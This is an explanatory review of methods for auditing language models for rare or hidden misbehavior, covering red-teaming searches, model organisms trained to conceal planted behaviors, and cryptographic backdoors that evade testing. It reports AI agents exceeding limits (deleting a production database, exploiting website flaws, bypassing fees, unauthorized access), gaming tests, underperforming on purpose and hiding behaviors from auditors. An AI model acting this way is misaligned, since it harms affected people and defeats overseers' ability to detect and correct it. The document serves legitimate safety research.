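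Tests covered eight behaviors in four small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The method did better than the ordinary version of the same auditing tool in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. When the target behavior was Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm, the judge's average rating rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. Most of that gain came from the mixing, which reached 99.5% alone, while revising the messages alone reached 66%.

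But these percentages are not failure rates, because the responses come from the mixture rather than the unmodified target. *BLOOM-WILT* checks that the responses are plausible by averaging the probabilities that the target gives to their tokens. The average was 56%, slightly above the 51% for the ordinary tool. However, a response can have a high average and still be very unlikely. If 96 tokens have a probability of 60% and four have a probability of 1%, the average is still 58%, but the probability of getting all four unlikely tokens is one in 100 million. Including −log q, as the propensity bound does, would better indicate how rare the behavior is.

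The mixing also depends on the target misbehaving when instructed to. Gemma-4-E4B refused to encourage self-harm even when instructed, which may have given the method little guidance. Any second distribution made by prompting is likely to have the same weakness, which will be worst for the behaviors that safety training suppresses most strongly.

### What evaluators have to supply

Computing the propensity bound requires the probability that the target model assigns to any response the evaluator chooses. Developers have this for their own models, and anyone can compute it for a model with public weights. A service that returns only text doesn't provide it.

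Outside testers can search for prompts on an open model and then try them on other models. Li and colleagues did this for 50 requests that a model should refuse. Prompts developed on Llama-3.1 8B succeeded for 98% of the requests on a larger Llama model, but for at most 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model that wrote the prompts had learned from real user conversations, which may have included attacks written by people. When it was trained on synthetic conversations instead, the success rates fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. Much of the success on closed models may therefore have come from existing attacks.

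Evaluators also need a description of the behavior, written so that a judge can apply it. Schwettmann says this is harder than it sounds, since people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Transluce's tool Docent turns an informal description into detailed criteria, which experts can then review.

Errors in the criteria carry over to the bound, because it measures the probability of whatever the judge counts as the behavior. If the judge mistakes harmless advice for encouragement of self-harm, prompts that often produce such advice will score very well.

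## Searches that name no target behavior

The propensity bound only works if an evaluator can describe the behavior, but many failures surprise the people who built the model. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a startup's production database during a freeze on code changes (Transluce, *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, 2026). Without a description, the evaluator has no judge either, so something else has to direct the search.

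Researchers have tried broad lists of worrying behavior, written principles, the changes that training makes to a model, and quirks in the training data.

### How WeirdChat collected its patterns

WeirdChat, which Transluce released in July 2026, contains over 1,300 patterns of behavior and more than 175,000 annotated transcripts. Chowdhury and colleagues tested six models with public weights: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. They looked only for behavior that a single user message can elicit, in five broad areas: harm to the user, inappropriate or illicit behavior, false accounts of the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation.

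The work had five main steps:

1. **Draft a rubric.** Each rubric is a series of yes-or-no questions that decide whether a response shows a certain behavior.
2. **Search for prompts.** One method uses access to the model's internals to evolve prompts toward the behavior. The other writes and tests a large number of prompts without such access.
3. **Correct the rubric.** A person labels some of the transcripts that the search found. If the judge, Gemma 4 31B, disagrees with the labels, a language model revises the rubric. This repeats until the two match consistently.
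4. **Group and retest.** Similar prompts form one pattern, and many new responses from the target give an estimate of how often the behavior occurs.
5. **Rank the patterns.** A language model compares entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they are.

The search in step 2 looked for behaviors that already had a rubric. The judgment of whether a behavior was unexpected came in step 5, after the search had ended, so it did not guide the search.

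The results could still be surprising because a rubric describes the behavior but not what triggers it. Inkling, for instance, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. An evaluator could easily have planned to test for unwanted sexual advances, but probably wouldn't have thought to do so by asking about grout. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Russian answer to the English lifeboat question is different because the behavior itself is hard to anticipate. The announcement doesn't make clear whether a rubric covered answers in the wrong language or someone noticed this one while looking at something else.

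### How many patterns are harmful, and how often they recur

Chowdhury and colleagues describe some patterns as relatively benign, such as making up a user's name, and others as obviously dangerous. In one dangerous pattern, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a seriously ill user to end his life to save his family money. In the announcement, they don't report how many of the 1,300 patterns are harmful.

The ranking can't supply that number either. It uses Elo, a rating system from chess that turns the results of many comparisons into a score for each entry. In the usual version, an entry that leads another by 200 points should win about 76% of the comparisons between them. The scores put the patterns in order, but no particular score separates harmful from harmless. Since the ranking reflects both surprise and danger, a behavior may also rank high only because it is strange.

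The evidence on whether the behaviors recur is better. When Chowdhury and colleagues sampled new responses, some behaviors appeared consistently and others in only 1% of responses. The lowest rates are probably quite imprecise. The catalog averages about 135 transcripts per pattern, and if each estimate uses roughly that many responses, a rate of 1% is based on one or two examples.

Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six targets, which also creates some risk of shared mistakes. Checking the rubrics against human labels reduces this risk but may not remove it.

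### Building a judge from the model's own responses

Correcting a rubric after seeing real responses is a limited version of an older idea. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argued that red-teaming is of limited value to a team that already has an efficient classifier for the failure, since the team could simply use it to filter the model's responses. They proposed to start without a classifier:

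1. **Explore.** Collect many responses from the target, group them by similarity and take an equal number from each group, so that the sample isn't dominated by the most common kinds.
2. **Establish.** Have people label the sample, then train a classifier on their labels.
3. **Exploit.** Train an attacker to find prompts whose responses the classifier flags, with a bonus for varied prompts.

In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for false statements from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. Contractors labeled 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team included "neither" because the explore step had shown that many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to classify. Of the 20,000 statements, 60% counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

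Building the classifier this way seems to have helped. When the attacker was instead trained against a comparison classifier built from an existing set of true and false claims, it elicited toxic and violent text that made no factual claims, yet the classifier labeled 95% of the responses false. A classifier trained on labels from ChatGPT instead of people was also easy for the attacker to exploit.

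With the human labels, the attacker ended up producing prompts about US politics. The classifier rated 74% of the responses false, compared with 30% of the original sample. The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same classifier recognized only 44% of false statements in a separate test. Many of the published responses are also garbled fragments, so it is hard to say whether they are false or just meaningless.

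Sampling first also limits the method to fairly common failures. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20,000, and people can't label a behavior that isn't in the sample. Casper and colleagues had also already decided to look for falsehoods. They left for future work the case where the team has no prior idea of the failure.

### From written principles to kinds of question

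An evaluator who can't list a model's failures may still be able to say how it should behave. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a character specification, which is a list of principles for the model's behavior. The 12 principles come from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and include rules against sexism and against supporting illegal behavior.

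Some researchers search for categories of question, such as "questions in Chinese about family roles", instead of single prompts. They reason that a finely tuned prompt, like one an investigator agent might write, is unlikely to come up in real use, whereas some user will probably ask a question that falls within a category.

To keep the questions realistic, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million questions from public sets of user messages and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each. They used this data to train one model that writes categories and another that writes questions within a category. For each principle, they also trained a scoring model on comparisons of which response violated it more severely.

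Searches that used only this score often found questions resembling deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Rahn and colleagues therefore added a filter:

score = r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise the minimum score

Here r(x, y) measures how badly response y to question x violates the principle, f(x) measures how innocent the question looks, and τ is a threshold the evaluator sets. A high threshold leaves only questions that don't seem to ask for bad behavior.

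The first of two search methods uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes categories. The reward for each category is based on the worst response to 16 of its questions. This worked better than using the average, possibly because it gives more credit for occasional failures. If 5% of the questions in a category lead to a violation, a sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one.

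The second method keeps the five worst question-response pairs found so far. A language model describes what the questions have in common, and the search tries new questions that fit all or part of the description, along with some from random categories. Trying parts of the description helps isolate the attributes that matter.

The table shows the average score of the best category found for GPT-4.1-Mini, using 102,400 questions per search. Higher scores mean worse violations, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

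| Principle violated | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Repeated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal behavior | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

The scoring models learned from comparisons, so a response that scores d points higher than another should be the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For illegal behavior, reinforcement learning raised the score by about 4 points, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The table doesn't give a number of failures because there is no score at which a response starts to count as a violation. The same scoring models also guided the searches, which may have learned to exploit the models' mistakes.

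The scores in the table also leave out the filter, so although they are good evidence that the searches find worse responses than random sampling does, they don't measure how well the searches find *surprising* ones. The evidence for that is a set of examples from the filtered searches. When asked for business ideas in the unofficial but legal "grey market" for cars, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested several felonies. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as if recalling its own childhood in China.

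Some of the examples are not clearly failures. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future, Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule over humanity. The principle forbids threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy, and a prediction doesn't necessarily do either. A first-person essay about a festival may also be what the user wanted.

### Looking for behavior in the wrong place

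*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a different kind of failure, where a model does something that would be fine in another context. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Contradicting a user is sometimes right, but something about this question seems to have triggered it at the wrong time.

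Their search method, SURF, also combines attributes of questions, but it trains no models. It has a language model write 360 prompts per round, each with up to five attributes, and a judge scores the responses from 0 to 100 against a rubric. The search stores the prompts with the highest scores. The weight of an attribute a in the next round is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that contain it:

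w(a) = Σ sⱼ, over all stored prompts j that have attribute a

Suppose the store holds three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two use formal vocabulary and only the third mentions cars, the weights are 170 and 30, so the next round will pick formal vocabulary nearly six times as often as cars. If every response scored zero, all the weights would be zero and could not guide the search.

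Murray and colleagues ran up to 15 searches in parallel for each behavior and kept 75 prompts in total. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that led to a failure.

| Model | Unnecessary code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
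| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

A figure of 100% means the search filled its list with failures, not that the model refuses every harmless request. The 1% for Opus could mean that the model rarely makes this mistake or that the search didn't find the right attributes.

The failures depended little on the prompts' exact wording. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, rewrote each prompt 20 times, and sampled 100 responses to each version. Except for unneeded mathematics, which the searches seldom found, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced it only slightly.

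### Using what training changed

SURF still requires a rubric. A developer who has an earlier and a later version of a model can get some direction for the search without one by looking at what training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate these changes.

Before a language model picks its next word piece, it gives every possible piece a score called a logit. The method computes these scores with both versions of the model and combines them:

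amplified = after + α × (after − before)

The number α sets how much to exaggerate the change. Each piece gets a weight of p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful opening from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, its weight is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the weight of everything else is about 0.98, so its probability becomes about 9%. If the probability had been 1% both before and after training, it would have stayed at 1%.

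The method can therefore find failures that training introduced or made more likely, but not those that training left unchanged. Goodfire tested it on three small or medium-sized models.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
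| A model with a hidden trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The first row counts harmful answers to a question about marriage, which had nothing to do with the medical training. In the second row, the prompt asked the model to say something harmful. The model still refused every time under ordinary sampling, but by the end of the run it complied in 1 of 100 responses, so amplification gave an early warning. The model in the third row repeats a hostile phrase when its trigger appears, and training had apparently made the phrase slightly more likely without the trigger too.

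Rates like these make it practical for a person to act as the judge. With amplification, someone who reads 100 responses from the first model has about a 97% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 1% without it. They don't need to know in advance what the failure looks like, as long as they recognize it when they see it.

The first test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because Goodfire had reason to expect a change on the prompt it chose. That prompt, the marriage question, came from earlier research on how harmful training data affects unrelated answers. The judge was also rather strict, and labeled as harmful an answer that advised the user to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving him. Goodfire also warns that amplification overstates how common a behavior is, and that responses become incoherent if α is too large.

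### Clues in the training data

Training data can also help researchers decide where to look. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, which starts from a failure, finds training examples with similar responses, and then checks which attributes the questions in those examples share. They used it on Tülu 3, whose developers at the research institute Ai2 had published all its training data.

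Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. TURF traced this to programming datasets with unusually formal questions. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset.

A shared attribute doesn't prove that the data caused the failure, so Murray and colleagues also retrained Tülu 3 with different data. About 250 of the original examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. It had also learned to reject true ones, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It rejected fewer true claims when the researchers removed some of the 250 examples or added others in which the claim was true.

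An auditor could also start from the training data and look for a failure it might cause. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a typesetting language, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use a software library that the finished model can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often, made up the library's results and got more answers wrong.

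This test needed only an odd pattern in the data and an answer key, not a harm score or rubric. But few outside auditors could do the same with a leading commercial model, because its training data is seldom public.

### Surprise as a score

These methods mostly still use a score but change where they apply it. SURF instructs its judge to prefer surprising responses and realistic questions, so surprise is part of the score that directs the search. Rahn and colleagues approximate surprise by combining an innocent question with a bad response. WeirdChat uses surprise to rank results so that people know which to look at first.

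Surprise can guide a search even when every response has the same harm score. Refusals may all score zero for harm, for example, but some can still be more surprising than others. However, a model's strangest responses may be unrelated to its most dangerous ones, in which case surprise is a deceptive reward.

WeirdChat and SURF use a language model to judge whether a behavior is surprising, and that model may fail to flag habits it shares with the target, plausibly including flattery of the user. Serious failures can also be unsurprising, and a search that favors behaviors new to the reader would tend to rank them low.

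People can correct some of this by reading the transcripts. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior* recommends writing rubrics from concrete examples, because the examples reveal exceptions that are hard to foresee. It also calls for tools that bring new behaviors to people's attention. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a similar approach, in which researchers think of settings where an agent's failure could plausibly do harm, simulate them with the auditing tool Petri, and read the transcripts. The researchers are not limited to a fixed list of behaviors, but they can only notice behaviors in settings that somebody thought to simulate. They advise caution about the frequencies they report because they were deliberately looking for interesting failures.

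### Failures noticed in the records

Some failures come to light without any search for prompts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

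Anthropic observed these actions during evaluations and ordinary internal use, and says they had minimal impact. A fixed grid of harm types would probably not have included most of them. They are also hard to produce in a test that covers only a chatbot's answers, because they depend on access to real websites.

Noticing such actions requires searching very large numbers of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, describes how the company found four more serious cases this way, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

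A first review of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic came across the missed transcripts, which contained the fourth case, in August while gathering material to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then checked about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed in the second. The scan found the same four cases and no others as severe. It could be this thorough because Anthropic already knew what kind of failure to look for. The first stage would have missed any failure that left no sign of internet access.

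## Tests on models with deliberately hidden behaviors

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found four serious cases, but nobody can say for certain how many it missed. Searches on any ordinary model have this problem, because there is no list of the model's failures to check the results against. Researchers therefore train a known behavior into a model, which they call a *model organism*, and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the behavior is. The miss rate is the share of audits that fail to identify the planted behavior.

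Human teams have tried a few times to find hidden behaviors in models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) describes one exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which testers who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor and gives it 56 models to investigate.

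### How AuditBench plants a behavior and hides it

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in a particular setting. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

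Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior.

Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions from another model playing PRISM-4 and had a language model rewrite them as answers that did not reveal the behavior. They trained some of the target models to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say. KTO reduced confessions more. Each of the 14 behaviors was planted in two ways and hidden in two ways, for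 a total of 56 models.

All the models showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, apparently from a matching set that Sheshadri and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. If the Llama models have the same weakness, the auditor may have missed some behaviors because the models rarely showed them.

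### What the auditor knows and how it searches

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is told that PRISM-4 has a specific misaligned behavior that someone inserted on purpose, but not what the behavior concerns. Its instructions also rule out several things, such as ordinary refusals and garbled text. The auditor of a real model would have less information, since a real model might have no hidden behavior or a dozen. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reused this auditor with a bigger hint, telling it to look for a biased preference. The auditor still had to name the preference, such as one for owls.

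The instructions describe a search loop:

1. Collect clues and write a ranked list of hypotheses in a log.
2. Test each promising hypothesis with several similar triggers and a neutral comparison. If the model seems too kind to one company's researchers, for example, the auditor could ask the same question as a researcher from another company.
3. Compare the content of the answers and narrow down the trigger.
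4. Write a file on each candidate behavior as soon as a test shows a difference, then continue with other hypotheses.

Automated messages prompt the auditor to keep exploring until it has written 25,000 tokens, even if it is certain that it has found the planted behavior. The auditor then keeps its ten best candidates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether any of them captures the behavior, rejecting vague descriptions.

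The log and the candidate files work somewhat like an archive. The auditor keeps one file per behavior and keeps weaker candidates when a stronger one appears, much as quality-diversity search keeps the best example of each kind. It can also continue an earlier conversation, which resembles the return step in Go-Explore. But no formula determines how different two candidates must be or which one to return to, so the search depends on Haiku's judgment. The instructions also include nothing about sharing files between audits, so repeated audits of one model may keep trying the same ideas.

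Haiku often failed to form the right hypothesis even when it had good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this cheating. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Auditors who read summaries describing exactly this behavior mistook it for sycophancy.

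### Success rates by tool

By default, the auditor can chat with the target and add to its system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time and, with each tool, ran 16 audits per model, or 896 in total. The table shows the main results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Batches of text for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
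| Batches of prompts with the start of the target's answer already written | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests run by the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the behavior in 42% of audits. It did worse with some tools than with none. Targets with the honesty change often produced false confessions, which led the auditor to investigate misbehavior the targets didn't have.

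In a batch, a second model writes up to 100 different prompts at a time. The gain from batches seems to support the idea that variety helps, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety. Batches also produce many more responses, and the limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't count what the tools return. Auditors without batches also used their tools less, and never tried ordinary text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

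Detection rates differed widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. With no extra tool, the auditor identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the first in 37 audits and the second in 41. On one model, the auditor without extra tools detected skepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. At that rate, five independent audits would all miss it 72% of the time. With a tool that describes the target's internal activity in words, the auditor found it in 14 of 16, so changing tools can help much more than repeating the same audit.

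AuditBench measures misses better than false alarms. An audit succeeds if any of its ten candidates is right, with no penalty for wrong ones. All 56 models also have a planted behavior, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a convincing behavior in a model where nobody had planted one.

### Why demonstrations are harder to audit

The auditor's success depended as much on how the behavior was planted as on which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models that had learned the behavior from documents and learned to hide it through supervised fine-tuning. The rate was only 22.2% for models that had learned the behavior from demonstrations and learned to hide it through KTO.

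The difference was even larger for the best tool, batches of text completions. Audits using it succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so its average on demonstration-trained models must have been about 31%.

The likely reason is that the documents describe the behavior in words. A model trained on 40,000 of them can repeat the description when it continues a memo or a report, much as it did in training. Demonstrations train a model to behave a certain way without describing the behavior, so the auditor has to create the right situation and recognize the pattern in the answers. The confessions fit this explanation. Before any training to hide the behavior, all the document-trained models confessed frequently, but most of the demonstration-trained ones didn't confess reliably.

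Developers are unlikely to train a model on thousands of documents describing a failure they don't know about, so the results for demonstrations are probably a better guide to accidental failures. Those results are also more discouraging. On the demonstration-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than no tool, and the best added only about two percentage points.

### The missing comparison

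A short literature search found no study that compares novelty search, curiosity bonuses or archive methods with one another on the same planted behaviors, so there is little basis for saying which would miss the fewest hidden failures in a language model.

Researchers could run such a test on AuditBench by keeping the targets, the judge and the number of target responses the same, and changing only the rule for choosing the next prompt. Distinguishing a success rate of 35% from one of 45% would take roughly 370 independent audits per method, fewer than the 896 that Sheshadri and colleagues ran for each tool. In practice it would take more, because audits of the same model aren't independent. The test would reveal little about extremely rare failures, since most of AuditBench's models show their behavior readily in the right setting. To study those failures, researchers would need to plant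 behaviors with much rarer triggers.

The closest existing work is a pilot study, *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026). Yadav planted seven defects, one at a time, in an airline's customer-service agent and checked whether a fixed set of tests detected them. A language model had written 90 tests, one for each combination of 30 policy requirements and three kinds of scenario. Sets of 30 tests that covered only routine scenarios detected none of the defects. Sets of the same size that covered all three kinds detected a defect in 6 of 140 trials, and five of those six involved the same defect, which made the agent always transfer customers to a human. This is only weak evidence that more varied tests detect more defects, and the study did not use earlier results to search for new tests.

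The study is more informative about how to score an archive, because it shows that an evaluator who averages over the whole archive can miss a complete failure in a few of its cells. A defect counted as detected only if the overall pass rate clearly fell by more than 10 percentage points. Yadav removed the agent's tool for canceling reservations, which affected 12 of the 90 tests. The agent had previously passed eight of those 12 and now failed all eight. These failures could lower the overall pass rate by only 8.9 points (8/90), so the defect didn't count as detected. Among the 12 affected tests alone, the pass rate fell by 67 points.

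### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A better search method would not find every hidden behavior. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest developer can plant a trigger that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. With a secret key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing the application slightly.

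The method uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for a message, and a public key lets anyone check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge one, even after seeing valid signatures for other messages. The company builds this check into the model:

1. Treat one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, give the original model's answer.
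3. If it is valid, give the answer the company wants.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If one in 2²⁵⁶ possible strings is valid, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. A signature with one wrong bit gets the same answer from both models, so novelty search, curiosity bonuses and archives have no near misses to build on.

The proof assumes that the tester doesn't have the secret key and can use only efficient algorithms, ones whose running time doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the problem. It also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography relies on them.

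A tester who can read the model's weights still can't find a triggering input, but might notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone with all the weights and training data can't tell whether the network has a backdoor. This proof relies on further assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

These results mean that passing black-box tests can never rule out a trigger planted by a capable, dishonest developer. They imply much less about accidental failures, because ordinary training has no secret key and no obvious reason to produce a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that anyone may be able to exploit a classifier's natural weaknesses, whereas exploiting their backdoor requires the key. An ordinary user would almost never set off such a trigger by chance, so it matters only if someone uses it deliberately,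 while accidental failures matter because ordinary users can run into them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that whether a defender can find a trigger also depends on how the attacker plants it. Suppose the attacker can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the behavior. The attacker can then plant only a trigger rule that training can learn from those examples, and a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Accidental triggers also come from training, so similar reasoning may apply to them, although the proof doesn't cover them.

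But Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, while an auditor has to find the first one. Even a trigger that doesn't use cryptography can be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-piece passwords. If every wrong password gets a normal answer, a tester who sees only the answers gets no more guidance than in the signature case. Access to the weights can help, since some methods use them to reconstruct triggers.

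### How much planted behaviors say about natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural failures. Training a model on one narrow behavior leaves traces that researchers can read in its internal activity, and a behavior that developed more gradually might not. But these models were also trained to conceal their behavior, and most models with natural failures probably were not. Audits could therefore miss natural failures more or less often than they miss the behaviors in AuditBench.

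Planting a behavior can also introduce unintended defects. In the first versions of the KTO models, a mistake in the training data made some models continue past their own answer and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20% of the transcripts they sampled, then retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The benchmark would have scored an auditor's correct report of this defect as wrong.

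Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined whether such side effects influence audits of 163 medical models with planted biases about a patient's race, gender or age. A tool that reads internal activity revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. It revealed less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest there is no simple way to correct for unrealistic training. According to the same paper, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers train the models.

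A tool that works on planted behaviors may also do worse on older ones. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes models describe what they have learned. It learned from hundreds of models with known behaviors, all built from the same original model. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 59% of audits on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their tests. (Those tests had different baseline results from the ones above, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completions.)

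The researchers then tested two behaviors that were already in the original model when they trained the add-on. Between 8% and 10% of responses described the behavior, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviors after training it. Natural failures may often be like the earlier behaviors, since they can arise at any stage of training.

Planted behaviors are still useful for comparing methods under known conditions, but even the ranking of tools can change with the training method. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviors will also help with natural ones. One way to find out is to test both kinds, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) does with models that have planted triggers and two released Chinese models that may censor political topics.

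Researchers could also take natural failures already documented, such as entries in WeirdChat, and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about them finds them. This would give a miss rate for real failures, but only for those that an earlier search could find.

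## From search results to failure rates

Searches and audits produce examples of failures. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often users will run into them, which examples alone can't show. It is an easy mistake to assume that a failure is common because a search found it, or that a model is safe because a search found nothing.

How often a failure occurs in deployment depends on both the prompt's elicitation probability and how often users write something like it. Suppose a search finds a prompt that produces a dangerous answer half the time, but only one message in a billion resembles it. A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day would see about one such failure a day. If a more ordinary kind of prompt makes up 1% of messages and produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, the same service would see 2,500 failures a day. A search for the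 highest elicitation probability would favor the rare prompt.

### What 10,000 tests without a failure prove

If each test has a probability p of failing, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

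The bound holds only if the tests are independent, their prompts come from the same mix as in real use, and the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

An adaptive search breaks the first two conditions, because each prompt depends on earlier results and needn't resemble what users write. The search may settle on one family of prompts and send 10,000 variations. If the target refuses them all, the tester has learned a lot about how it responds to that family but very little about how it responds to other prompts.

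An empty search is still some evidence of safety if the same method usually finds known failures, which can be tested with planted behaviors. The best AuditBench tool missed the planted behavior in 42% of audits. If a developer thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a hidden behavior, an empty audit with that tool should lower the estimate only to about 30%. Even that drop assumes that natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones and that the audit raises no false alarms.

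### Forecasting the worst query

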